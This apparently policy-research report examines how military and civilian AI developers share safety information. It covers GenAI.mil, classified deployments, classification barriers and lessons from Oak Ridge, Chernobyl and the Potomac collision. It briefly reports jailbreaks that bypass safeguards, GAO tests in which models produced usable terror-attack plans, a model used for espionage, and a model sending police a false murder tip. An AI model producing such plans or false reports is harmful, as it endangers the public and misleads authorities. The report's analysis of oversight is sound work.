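# Information sharing and coordination between military and civilian AI developers

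## Who develops military and civilian AI, and what would they need to tell each other?

Artificial intelligence is a dual-use technology, meaning the same system can serve civilian and military purposes. In the United States, the armed forces and intelligence agencies rely heavily on models from commercial companies, which sell closely related models to banks, hospitals and the general public. Both sides learn things that could help the other prevent harm. A company may find in testing that its new model can break into computers. An army unit may find that the model invents supply figures when records are incomplete. Such knowledge is safety information, which includes dangerous capabilities, failures and incidents, security flaws, reports of attacks, and methods of testing or protection.

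Coordination between military and civilian developers mostly means getting this information from the people who have it to the people who can act on it. How hard that is depends partly on who the developers are, and the two groups overlap a good deal.

### The developers

Private companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build most frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. *New Tools Are Needed to Address the Risks Posed by AI-Military Integration* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2024) explains why this blurs the line between military and civilian AI. A developer can fine-tune one base model (train it further on narrower material) for uses that have almost nothing in common. A general model can now attempt to summarise intelligence, choose targets and automate cyber operations, all tasks that once required purpose-built models.

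The same companies therefore also supply military editions. In 2025 the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since that September) awarded OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic up to $800 million to build systems for it, according to BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot*. Current policy favours such purchases. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump told national security agencies to adapt commercial or open-source AI, but allowed them to customise a model or develop their own where security or the mission rules out a commercial product.

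Defence contractors also develop military AI. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI platform for command and control and for combining intelligence. Anthropic's model Claude first reached classified networks inside Palantir's Maven toolkit. A failure there could have come from Claude, Palantir's software, the military's data or the way an officer used the system, and no single organisation would have had all the information needed to explain it.

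The government also develops AI itself. The memorandum directs the Department of Energy to build AI for national security missions, partly with companies. The military had chatbots such as NIPRGPT and CamoGPT before it bought commercial ones in bulk. Soldiers now build agents, programs in which a model carries out a series of steps on its own. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*, one Army team working with the 101st Airborne Division built an agent that cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15. The team didn't train a frontier model, but it should count as a developer for safety purposes because it made a new system that can fail in its own ways.

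### How far the two sides use the same models

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, is the clearest example of the overlap between military and civilian AI. It opened in December 2025 to more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as its only model. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Grok, from Elon Musk's SpaceX. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that all three are cleared for Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's grade for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified data.

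The Pentagon counted 1.7 million GenAI.mil users by the end of August, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. Within a month, a senior official was citing more than 2 million users in one week, Graham (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. Users had already built more than 100,000 custom agents by July, according to a count from the Pentagon's AI chief that Edwards (2026) reported in *Cameron Stanley*.

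Less is public about the classified networks, which the military uses for work such as mission planning and weapons targeting. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon pushes AI companies to deploy unrestricted models on classified military networks*, Claude was the only leading company's chatbot available on these networks in February 2026, and it was provided through third parties. In May the War Department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on the networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements cover Impact Level 6, for secret data, and Impact Level 7, which Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) described as a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems. The Pentagon gave no dates for deployment. Anthropic is on neither list because of a dispute over permitted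 uses, and MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reported that the Pentagon has since stopped using its products.

The military and civilian editions differ. OpenAI's February agreement for GenAI.mil lifted many of the company's usual restrictions on use but kept some safeguards, according to The Decoder. A weakness in the underlying model probably affects both editions, but results from testing the public edition's safeguards may not apply to the military one. This is one reason neither side can rely on the other's published results alone.

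### Five kinds of safety information

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, runs an exchange through which they share information about flaws, threats and what it calls capabilities of concern. Its issue brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, treats incidents separately. Incidents and testing methods bring the total to five kinds of information, and who learns first differs from one kind to the next.

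Companies usually discover dangerous capabilities, because they test a model before anyone else has it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds complicated software flaws and works out how to exploit them. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of flaws (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Military networks run much of the same software as everyone else's, so the people who defend them need to hear about such a model before hackers have anything like it.

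The military user is often the first to know about failures and incidents. MeriTalk reported a hypothetical case from Garrett Lee, a sales executive at Broadcom. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Somebody asks which units will struggle over the next 60 days. The system combines the sources into a list of weak points that appears in no single document and is more sensitive than any of them. Lee's company sells security products, so his example should be treated with some caution, but the same thing could happen outside the military. The model's developer would want to know about it, and so would a hospital about to connect the same model to its patient records.

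There is no settled definition of an AI incident. In the White House memorandum, "AI incident response" covers degraded performance and the loss or spillage of data, whether from malfunction or attack. That definition does not clearly cover a system that works as designed but still leads an officer to a bad decision, though this may be the kind of case developers most need to hear about.

Either the military or the civilian side may discover a security flaw. Suppose Google's staff are red-teaming Gemini, or deliberately attacking it to find weaknesses, and they discover a jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses its safeguards. The administrators of GenAI.mil need to know quickly, because the government edition may have the same flaw. If military testers find the jailbreak first, Google needs to know just as much, because only Google can retrain the model.

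Threat reports cover who is attacking and how, which intelligence agencies are better placed to know. One concern in the memorandum is malicious distillation, in which a rival asks a model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. The National Security Agency (NSA), the defence department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, might learn from intercepted messages that a foreign group is preparing to do this, but only the model's developer, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, could close the group's accounts.

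Some methods of testing and protection are easy to share. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian body in the Commerce Department that tests frontier models, has published a draft guide to measuring how much AI improves a person's ability to carry out a task. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, is taking public comments on the draft until February 22, 2027. Other methods are secret. Executive Order 14409, reproduced in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told agencies to build a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of AI models. The NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". The developer of such a model needs the result to choose its safeguards, and under the order agencies share results "as appropriate".

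Shoker and colleagues thought test results were among the more promising things to share, since they show what a model does while revealing little about how it was built. They added that testers see only part of what a large model can do. If one side's tests find no problems, that is therefore only weak evidence that the other side's tests will find none.

### Three routes

Safety information can travel from company to military, from military to company, or from one government agency to another.

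The June 2026 order gives companies a voluntary way to share information with the military. A developer may ask whether its model counts as a covered frontier model, and may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, according to Politico reporting relayed by SiliconANGLE.

For information going from government to companies, the memorandum directed the NSA and several departments to form partnerships with "willing" companies through the AI Security Center. The partnerships are meant to protect the companies' technology from theft and attack, and may include sharing threat intelligence, joint red-teaming and help with vetting staff. The passage does not mention telling developers when their models fail in military use, which is a considerable gap because only the military can observe those failures.

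Agencies also need to share information with one another. CAISI leads unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence department and the intelligence agencies, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The title is CAISI's new name, which follows a September 2026 order that told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" and changed nothing about the technology. The White House memorandum also calls for security agencies to exchange AI data and models, but for shared mission applications, and it does not mention failures.

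People who want to share information also need to know whom to contact. The Pentagon's central AI office became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, and its website then removed all names except those of its two most senior officials. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that Pentagon spokespersons would not say who was running the Maven programme. A supplier with a contract presumably has a contact, but an outside researcher with a warning about Maven may not have one.

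### What classification does

Governments restrict some information by law to people who have both a security clearance and a need to know it. The United States has three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to DW's coverage of the May agreements. A clearance means the government has decided, after a background check, that it can trust a person with material up to a certain level. A need to know means the person's work requires that particular item. An OpenAI engineer with a top secret clearance still may not read an Army incident report unless someone decides that the engineer's job requires it.

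The sensitive part of a report is often separate from the part that matters for safety. If a model misreads a satellite image during an operation, the location and target may be secret, while any user of the model could encounter the same kind of error. Someone with the authority to do so has to separate the two. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that hundreds of Pentagon officials can make the initial decision to classify information, and that an Air Force notice from August 2026 linked their outdated tools to high error rates and frequent overclassification. In an October memo, the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, complained that faulty procedures were preventing other parts of the department from using vital data. Data that can't move within the Pentagon is unlikely to reach an outside company.

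### Informal, voluntary and mandatory

An informal arrangement rests on personal contact or custom, with no signed agreement or duty to share information. For example, an Army engineer might call a former colleague at Google about a malfunction.

A voluntary agreement is written down and supported by an institution, but a party may refuse it or leave without legal penalty. The Frontier Model Forum's information exchange is one example. The Forum's member firms signed the agreement in March 2025, and Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part in the pilot. Companies use the exchange to share information with each other, and the Forum is still exploring what it might share with governments.

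A mandatory mechanism is a legal duty to report, submit to testing or obtain approval, with a penalty for failing to do so. Contracts fall between mandatory mechanisms and voluntary agreements. The White House memorandum requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no supplier can materially modify an AI system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. Suppliers must therefore disclose some changes, but this obligation applies only to companies that have chosen to sell to the military.

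The Frontier Model Forum argues for keeping voluntary information sharing separate from compulsory incident reporting. Sharing is continuous and runs in several directions, whereas a report follows a defined event and usually goes one way, to an authority. The Forum expects companies to share less if sharing can trigger reporting duties. Its members are the companies that a reporting law would bind, so they have an interest in this conclusion. The prediction could still be right, and it can be checked against the record of other industries.

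Central bodies also differ in power. A clearinghouse receives reports and passes them to those who can act, but it cannot approve or forbid anything itself. The June order created one for cybersecurity, which coordinates the search for software flaws, confirms them and helps distribute fixes. It deals with ordinary software that AI can help attack or repair, so it has no obvious place for a report that an AI system itself misbehaved. A vetting body must give its approval before a developer trains, releases or uses a model. The order expressly gives no authority for mandatory licensing of that kind. A company can still release a model after the NSA's director designates it a covered frontier model.

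### The question for the evidence

American policy on this was under review in late 2026. Leading AI companies had signed voluntary commitments at the White House on internal testing, outside audits and board oversight. TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'* reported that Trump then set up a Super Intelligence Force with 120 days to make recommendations, and that its work includes a review of how AI companies report breaches and hacks.

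The question is whether informal, voluntary arrangements get enough safety information shared between military and civilian developers, or whether formal, binding ones are needed. The best evidence comes from cases where whoever holds the information has a reason to withhold it, such as a company that could lose a contract, a unit that would have to admit a mistake, or an agency that would expose its source. Nearly any arrangement works when both sides gain from sharing. If voluntary channels have delivered bad news in the harder cases early enough for someone to act, there is little need to make sharing mandatory. Even if they have failed, someone would still need to show that a legal duty would have worked better, because people can comply by filing a late, vague report.

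## What has gone wrong when military and civilian programmes did not share safety information?

Nuclear power and aviation have had military and civilian sides for much longer than AI, and investigators can spend years working out who knew what after a serious accident. The cases here are a wartime uranium plant at Oak Ridge, the Soviet reactor design that failed at Chernobyl, and the 2025 collision of an Army helicopter and an airliner over Washington. In each case, people in one organisation knew something that people in another needed. But the failure to share information explains only part of what happened, because at Chernobyl, and to a large extent in Washington, the warning had already reached somebody who could have acted on it.

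### Oak Ridge

In the Manhattan Project, the US Army's programme to build an atomic bomb, scientists at Los Alamos in New Mexico designed the bomb. Companies working for the Army at Oak Ridge in Tennessee separated uranium-235, the explosive kind, from the much more common uranium-238. The Army deliberately kept the two sites apart. Richard Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below* that senior people at Oak Ridge knew they were separating uranium but not how the bomb worked, and that the staff under them had no idea what they were doing.

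The danger was that too much of the separated uranium would collect in one place. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small amount of uranium, most of the neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above a certain amount, the critical mass, the reaction keeps itself going. The Army knew roughly how much uranium a bomb needed (about 20 kilograms, as Feynman remembered it) and that the plant would never hold that much in purified form, so its officers concluded that there was no danger.

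They did not know that uranium dissolved in water can reach a critical mass with a small fraction of the amount otherwise needed, because water slows neutrons and slow neutrons are far better at splitting uranium-235. Feynman said the fraction was less than a tenth, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The radiation could kill people nearby, though there would be no explosion like a bomb's.

Los Alamos found out about the problem by luck. Oak Ridge kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 its samples contained, so the physicist Emilio Segrè said he would have to go and see what the staff there were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but Segrè went anyway. He saw workers wheeling along a large container of uranium solution and asked if they planned to handle the purified material the same way. When they said yes, he asked if it wouldn't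 explode. In Feynman's telling, the Army said this showed it should never have let any information in, because now everyone was upset.

Robert Oppenheimer, who ran Los Alamos, had Segrè go through the whole plant while two groups calculated how much material could safely come together. Feynman, who led one of the groups, then went to Oak Ridge and found the situation worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack in the room behind it. Because neutrons pass through walls, the two stacks had to be counted together when judging whether the material was safe.

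The simple remedies were to put cadmium in the solutions to absorb neutrons and to space out the boxes. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to hand over those instructions without the physics. Feynman answered that people could not obey a set of rules without understanding how they worked. He added, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless Oak Ridge was fully informed. The colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The engineers at Oak Ridge then set up groups to do their own calculations, and designed the next plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up.

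Feynman told this story long after the war, and he is its hero, so he probably improved the dialogue. Nobody can know whether the plant would have blown up, as he believed. Still, this is the case here where sharing information most clearly removed the danger. The knowledge was elementary at Los Alamos, and the engineers used it once they had it. Nobody at Oak Ridge could have asked for it, because nobody there knew they needed it. A need-to-know rule depends on someone correctly judging what others need, and here the officers making that judgement had the physics wrong themselves.

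The solution was informal, since it relied on one or two physicists making a trip, but Oppenheimer's refusal to accept responsibility gave it some force. His refusal came close to a veto, and without it the colonel might have settled for a list of rules.

### Chernobyl and the RBMK reactor

Soviet power engineers received a list of rules without the reasons for them. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, was responsible for the design of the RBMK, a large power reactor. A 1966 decree assigned that ministry to build the first RBMK plant, at Leningrad, and the civilian Ministry of Power, which also ran Chernobyl, to operate it. The main source is *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7, in which advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency revised their 1986 conclusions. The report also includes the findings of a Soviet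 commission led by N. A. Shteynberg.

A reactor runs steadily when each fission leads, on average, to exactly one more. Reactivity measures how far the reactor is from that balance. Power rises when reactivity is positive and falls when it is negative. Most neutrons appear at the instant of fission, but a small fraction, written β, appear later, some by many seconds. That delay gives people and machinery time to respond. If reactivity exceeds β, the chain reaction can grow without the late neutrons, and power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

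In an RBMK, graphite slows the neutrons, while water carries off the heat and absorbs some neutrons. When the water boils, the steam absorbs fewer neutrons but the graphite keeps slowing them, so reactivity rises. That raises the power, which makes more steam. The effect depended on the state of the fuel. With a fresh load, losing all the water changed reactivity by about −2β and would have shut the reactor down. With the partly used fuel of normal running, the change was between +4β and +5β. The design documents listed the change as negative in both conditions.

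The control rods had a separate fault. Operators stopped the reactor by lowering rods of neutron-absorbing material from above. Below each absorber hung a length of graphite, which kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. With a rod fully raised, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed out the water at the bottom. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so reactivity there rose before the absorber arrived. Engineers call this a positive scram, a scram being an emergency shutdown. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully, and if operators had already withdrawn nearly all of them, the shutdown could increase reactivity for the first eight seconds.

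On November 30, 1975, an accident at Leningrad's first RBMK reactor destroyed a fuel channel and released radioactivity. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. The weapons ministry then set up a commission on the safety of the design. Shteynberg's commission later examined the papers of the ministry's commission and concluded that its members had understood the real cause to be the reactor's own characteristics. Nobody told the people in charge of running the RBMK plants. The IAEA's advisers attributed this to poor communication between the operating organisations, and found that Chernobyl's staff did not know the nature or causes of the Leningrad accident.

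Operators did get a new rule about the operating reactivity margin, which is roughly the number of control rods' worth of absorber still in the core. Below 26 rods, they needed the chief engineer's permission to continue, and below 15 they had to shut down the reactor. According to an article in the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the authorities added these limits after the Leningrad accident, and staff at Chernobyl and other plants thought the limits were meant to keep power evenly distributed across the core. They did not know that the margin also determined whether the emergency shutdown would work. The margin was hard to check, because the computer that calculated it stood about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes.

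In late 1983 engineers measured the positive scram effect directly while starting up two RBMK reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other Chernobyl's Unit 4. The Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific manager, warned in December that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. Early in 1984 the chief design organisation told all the RBMK plants that it intended to limit the number of rods operators could withdraw completely to 150, out of 211 on the newer reactors. But nobody added the limit to the operating procedures or replaced the rods. The IAEA's advisers wrote that "apparently the matter was forgotten", and found a widespread view that the conditions in which the effect mattered would never occur.

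The conditions occurred on April 26, 1986, while operators at Chernobyl's Unit 4 were testing whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power dropped nearly to zero, and the operators withdrew most of the control rods to bring it back to 200 megawatts, about 6% of full power. A later calculation put the margin at eight rods. At 1:23:40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button. Shteynberg's commission cited models in which the power then rose by a factor of several tens in about five seconds, enough to burst fuel channels and destroy the reactor. The IAEA's advisers thought the rods had probably been decisive, though they accepted that the exact sequence may never be known for certain. They also continued to criticise the operators for changing the test as they went along.

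Soviet officials told the IAEA in August 1986 that the Chernobyl staff were to blame, and did not mention the control rods. Only in 1987 did they acknowledge the "positive scram", in which inserting the rods to shut down the reactor could briefly raise its power. Yet they had announced a list of technical measures within six weeks of the accident, and Shteynberg's commission took this as evidence that the designers had understood all along how to make the reactor safer. Over the following years they installed new rods and extra absorbers, doubled the minimum margin to 30 rods and added a separate shutdown system that acts in 2.5 seconds.

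Sharing the 1975 findings might have prevented the accident. Shteynberg's commission thought that operators who understood the danger might not have taken the risk, which seems plausible, although it is also what one would expect people to say afterwards. Sending the 1983 warning again would have done little good, because the designers had already sent it to the plants. It apparently never reached the control room in a form that meant anything to the operators, and the organisation that sent it could have replaced the rods itself.

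The Soviet system had no one independent who could insist on a repair. Until 1984 the state committee that supervised nuclear safety was a division of the weapons ministry, which was responsible for the design. The country did have binding rules. Shteynberg's commission found that the design of Unit 4 broke nine articles of the 1974 safety regulations, some of them about this emergency system, and that the authorities had approved the design anyway. The existence of these rules complicates the use of Chernobyl as an argument for mandatory mechanisms.

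### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter on a training flight hit an American Airlines jet landing at Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, covers every system that might have recorded a near miss and lists who could see the contents.

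| Record | Who could see it | Close encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots' voluntary reports | Airlines and a pooled FAA programme | 85 (February 2020 to October 2024) |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | FAA and the pooled programme | 26 (January 2011 to August 2023) |
| Controllers' mandatory reports | FAA and the pooled programme | 90 (March 2013 to March 2024) |
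| NASA's reporting system | Anyone | 33 (1988 to 2024) |
| Radar tracks | FAA and the pooled programme | 15,214 within one nautical mile and 400 feet vertically, 85 of them within 1,500 feet and 200 feet vertically (October 2021 to December 2024) |
| Army near-miss reports | Army only | None (October 2019 to February 2025) |

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the civilian agency that runs air traffic control, also had tracks showing how high the helicopters flew. Military aircraft made 79% of the helicopter flights on the routes near the airport in the 13 months before the crash. On the stretch of Route 4 where the collision happened, 260 of 523 flights went above the permitted altitude at some point.

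The Army had almost no safety data of its own. Its pilots could report near misses, but reporting was voluntary, and the only Army battalion that regularly flew around Washington had no hazard reports on file about the routes. The Army also did not collect flight data from its helicopters for safety purposes. Defence department policy required it to, but an Army official testified that the Office of the Secretary of Defense had declined to pay for the programme. The Army did not usually look at outside data, such as the FAA's, either.

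This is some of the better evidence comparing voluntary and mandatory reporting, and it is mixed. Controllers filed about eight mandatory reports a year on these encounters and about two voluntary ones. But airline pilots filed about 18 a year under a voluntary scheme that anonymised reports and carried no punishment. The comparison is rough because the periods and the rules about what to report differ. A more striking difference is that radar recorded far more encounters than controllers or pilots reported.

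The NTSB listed the absence of effective data sharing and analysis as a contributing factor in the crash. The probable cause it gave began with the FAA's decision to put a helicopter route close to a runway approach and its failure to review the route or act on earlier recommendations. The FAA did not need the Army's permission to look at its own radar data, but it did not routinely count the encounters. It restricted the airspace straight after the crash and removed the dangerous part of Route 4 from the charts on March 14, steps it could have taken a year earlier with information it already held.

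Sharing safety information could have helped the Army. The NTSB found that the Black Hawk's crew were above the maximum altitude for the route partly because the Army had not made sure its pilots knew about the error tolerances of their altimeters. If the FAA had regularly sent the Army a count of flights above the limit, the Army would have had a reason to investigate. It might then have checked the altimeters, since they are one of the first places to look.

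The danger was also harder to see then than it is now. Airliners carry equipment that sounds an alarm for the pilot to climb or descend when another aircraft gets too close. Near this airport, these alarms occurred on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally, ranking the airport 114th of 257. When analysts could confidently identify a helicopter that had triggered an alarm, it nearly always belonged to a police or medical operator. An analyst with only the alarm data would have had little reason to single out this airport or call the Army.

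The NTSB made 50 recommendations, 33 of them to the FAA and 8 to the Army. On information sharing, it asked for a standard measure of how close aircraft come to each other and a process for promptly notifying everyone involved in a close encounter. It asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how air traffic facilities exchange data with outsiders. It asked the Army to monitor flight data from helicopters in busy airspace and find out what discourages its pilots from filing reports. The recommendations are not binding, and the NTSB had just described others that were ignored.

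### What carries over to AI

The closest parallel is the RBMK reactor. The Soviet Union built the same design at several sites, so a fault discovered at Ignalina was also present at Chernobyl. The military and public versions of an AI model can share a flaw in the same way. Fixing a model should be much quicker than fixing a reactor, since a company can change the software without rebuilding anything. But material changes to the military version need the government's approval, so a finished fix could still have to wait until an official understands why it matters.

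Instructions without reasons are also likely to cause problems. A company might tell an Army unit never to let an agent work on more than a certain number of records at once. It might not say that the agent starts inventing entries beyond that point, because the explanation would reveal something about how the model was built. The unit would then take the limit for a guideline about something else, much as Chernobyl's operators did with theirs, and exceed it on a busy night. The same could happen if the military asked a company for a change and classified the reason.

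The Washington case suggests not relying too heavily on people to report problems, because the radar recorded thousands of encounters that no pilot or controller wrote up. AI systems can log what users asked and what the model did, and searching those logs might reveal failures that users never noticed or that nobody thought worth reporting. But logs from a classified network would also be classified, so the military would have to search them itself or clear some of the developer's staff to do it.

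Other parts of these cases apply poorly to AI. Investigators could measure the distance between aircraft in feet, and physicists could calculate how much uranium was too much. Language models have no equivalent measure, and there is not even an agreed definition of an AI incident, so two organisations that both wanted to share near misses might count different things. Sharing safety information is also riskier in AI. News that helicopters were flying too high would not easily help anyone bring down an airliner, whereas a working jailbreak is useful to an attacker until someone fixes the flaw. Oak Ridge is closer to AI in this respect. What Feynman explained there was part of the secret of the bomb, so the colonel had a real reason to hesitate.

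These cases are also a biased sample, because people know about them only because they ended in disaster or made a good story. Presumably armies and companies have kept many other things from each other with no bad result. Nobody investigates those, so no one can tell from these cases how often secrecy causes harm.

These cases suggest paying more attention to how recipients handle warnings. Most proposals for AI reporting concern who must send them, but at Chernobyl the designers did send a warning, and in Washington the FAA had not acted on its own. In 2025 the Army changed its system so that every report goes to the safety officer of the unit concerned, who has to respond in some way. This is a small rule, and an officer could satisfy it with a form letter. But the plants that received the 1984 letter about the control rods had no such duty, and a required reply would at least have given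 somebody a reason to ask what had happened to the new limit.

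## What stops safety information from crossing between the two sides?

The 1984 warning about the RBMK's control rods at least reached the plants. A similar warning about an AI model might never leave the organisation that found the fault. Secrecy rules or the design of a military network can hold it back. Even if nothing is secret, a company's lawyers may advise against sending the warning.

### Classified test results

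When testers build tasks for an AI model from classified information, the model's answers and often the test's verdict become classified too, because a reader could use them to infer the original information. Suppose the NSA learns that foreign hackers are using an unpublished flaw in a brand of router, and tests whether a new model can find and exploit the same flaw. A transcript of a successful attempt would reveal which flaw the agency knows about, and perhaps how it found out. The agency might therefore tell the developer only that the model had crossed a danger threshold. The developer would know that its safeguards needed work, but not which requests they should have blocked. The classified hacking tests under the June 2026 order carry this risk.

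Testers can share their findings with developers more easily when they avoid classified material. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, secretly tested Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test*, each model produced a usable plan for a vehicle bomb or a drone attack on the power grid in under 12 hours. GAO left the prompts out of its public report and did not disclose which model received which scenario, but its staff could still discuss more than 300 prompts with one of the companies. If the prompts had been classified, few people at the company could have heard them.

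Some of this secrecy is unnecessary. The Pentagon's October memo on faulty classification launched a trial of an Air Force system that uses AI to help classify information. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* that the department has a backlog of about 140 million pages on paper. Josh Wallin of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, told Lawrence that most information is often not sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. He also warned that an adversary can piece a secret together from several harmless releases. Incident reports carry this risk, since fifty reports of a model misreading photographs might show what the military uses it for and where, even if each report reveals little.

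### What a company can see on a classified network

A company can monitor its public service for misuse and malfunction. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign, and CNAS (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's monitoring had caught it. Most of the staff who do this monitoring can't see inside a classified network. If a model began inventing coordinates there, they would probably hear of it only if a user complained to someone allowed to pass the complaint on.

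How much a supplier can see of the military's use of its models depends on its contract. The arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) should give the company a fairly good view. The military reaches the models through the cloud, and OpenAI runs the safeguards itself, including classifiers that screen the models' inputs and outputs. OpenAI engineers with clearances help the government use the system, and cleared safety researchers are also involved. But the contract language that OpenAI published is about which uses are permitted, in areas such as surveillance and autonomous weapons. It doesn't give the company a right to logs, set how long anyone must keep them, or require the department to report incidents.

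Employing staff with security clearances only partly solves the problem. An OpenAI researcher who saw a failure on the classified network could adjust the classifiers there, but might not be allowed to explain the failure to uncleared colleagues training the next public model.

Outsiders know less about the other suppliers. Senator Elizabeth Warren complained in a July 2026 letter, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*, that the Pentagon had given virtually no details of its contracts for classified systems. The Intercept sued for the contracts that the Pentagon signed in July 2025 with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*). Of these contracts, only OpenAI's covers deployment on a classified network. The public therefore can't check whether Google, for example,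 receives logs or incident reports from classified networks.

A company that does learn of a fault may still be unable to fix it. The Associated Press article *Anthropic seeks to debunk Pentagon's claims about its control over AI technology* (2026) reports that Anthropic told an appeals court in April that it could not manipulate Claude once the model was on the Pentagon's classified networks. Anthropic was responding to the suggestion that it might sabotage military systems, and the government does not want suppliers to have that kind of control. But without that control, a company presumably can't repair a model from outside the network.

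### Separate military versions

Until 2026, models on classified networks could read secret documents but were not trained on them. In March a US defence official told MIT Technology Review about a plan to change this, according to a summary in The Decoder, *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. A company would put a copy of its model in an accredited data centre and train it further on material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff with clearances would see it only in rare cases. The official said the department would first try this with unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images.

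When a model is trained on classified documents, what it learns from each one is spread across many of its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so nobody can reliably find the secret parts and delete them. Punto Informatico's *Il Pentagono vuole modelli AI addestrati con dati militari* relayed experts' warning that such a model could reveal secrets, including names of military personnel, to users without permission to see them. Treating the entire copy as classified is the obvious precaution, but it prevents the company from taking the copy back to its own offices to study.

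Suppose a military copy of a commercial model starts reporting guesses as confirmed sightings. The copy may have picked up the habit from intelligence reports, or the original model may have the same fault, in which case the banks and hospitals that use it have the problem too. An engineer would normally give both models the same prompts and compare the answers. But the prompts that trigger the fault probably contain secrets, so someone has to write unclassified substitutes. If the public model answers those correctly, it may not have the fault, or the substitutes may have failed to trigger it. Fixes to the public model are also hard to transfer to the military copy, which keeps its old weights until someone retrains it, and the correction might not survive another round of training on classified data.

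The versions may also differ in what they refuse to do. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) described a contract document that called for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI says the document was a Pentagon draft and that it rejected the wording. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the document was the signed contract, but withdrew the statement hours later. Even on OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked for such a model. If any supplier provided one, the military could learn little about it from tests of how well the public version refuses dangerous requests.

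### Why companies keep quiet

Companies also hold back information that isn't classified. The Frontier Model Forum warns that sharing loses its value quickly when participants fear regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage.

The competitive worry is partly about trade secrets. To explain why a jailbreak works, OpenAI might have to tell the Pentagon, which also buys from OpenAI's rivals, how it trained the model to refuse requests. The Forum's members addressed this problem among themselves by agreeing to limit how recipients may use shared information, but the military is not part of that agreement. Under it, a member can use the information to improve safeguards or detect threats, for instance, but not to build a better product.

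A written warning also proves that the company knew about a problem, so if a hospital's system later harms a patient because of the same flaw, the patient's lawyers will want to see the warning. In GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), several experts called insufficient data sharing a key challenge. Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026) reports that the experts also saw uncertainty about liability as a major reason for reluctance to share information about AI tools. Companies still disclose some problems. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide, according to Law360's *Anthropic Says Claude Gave False Murder Tip To Philly Cops*.

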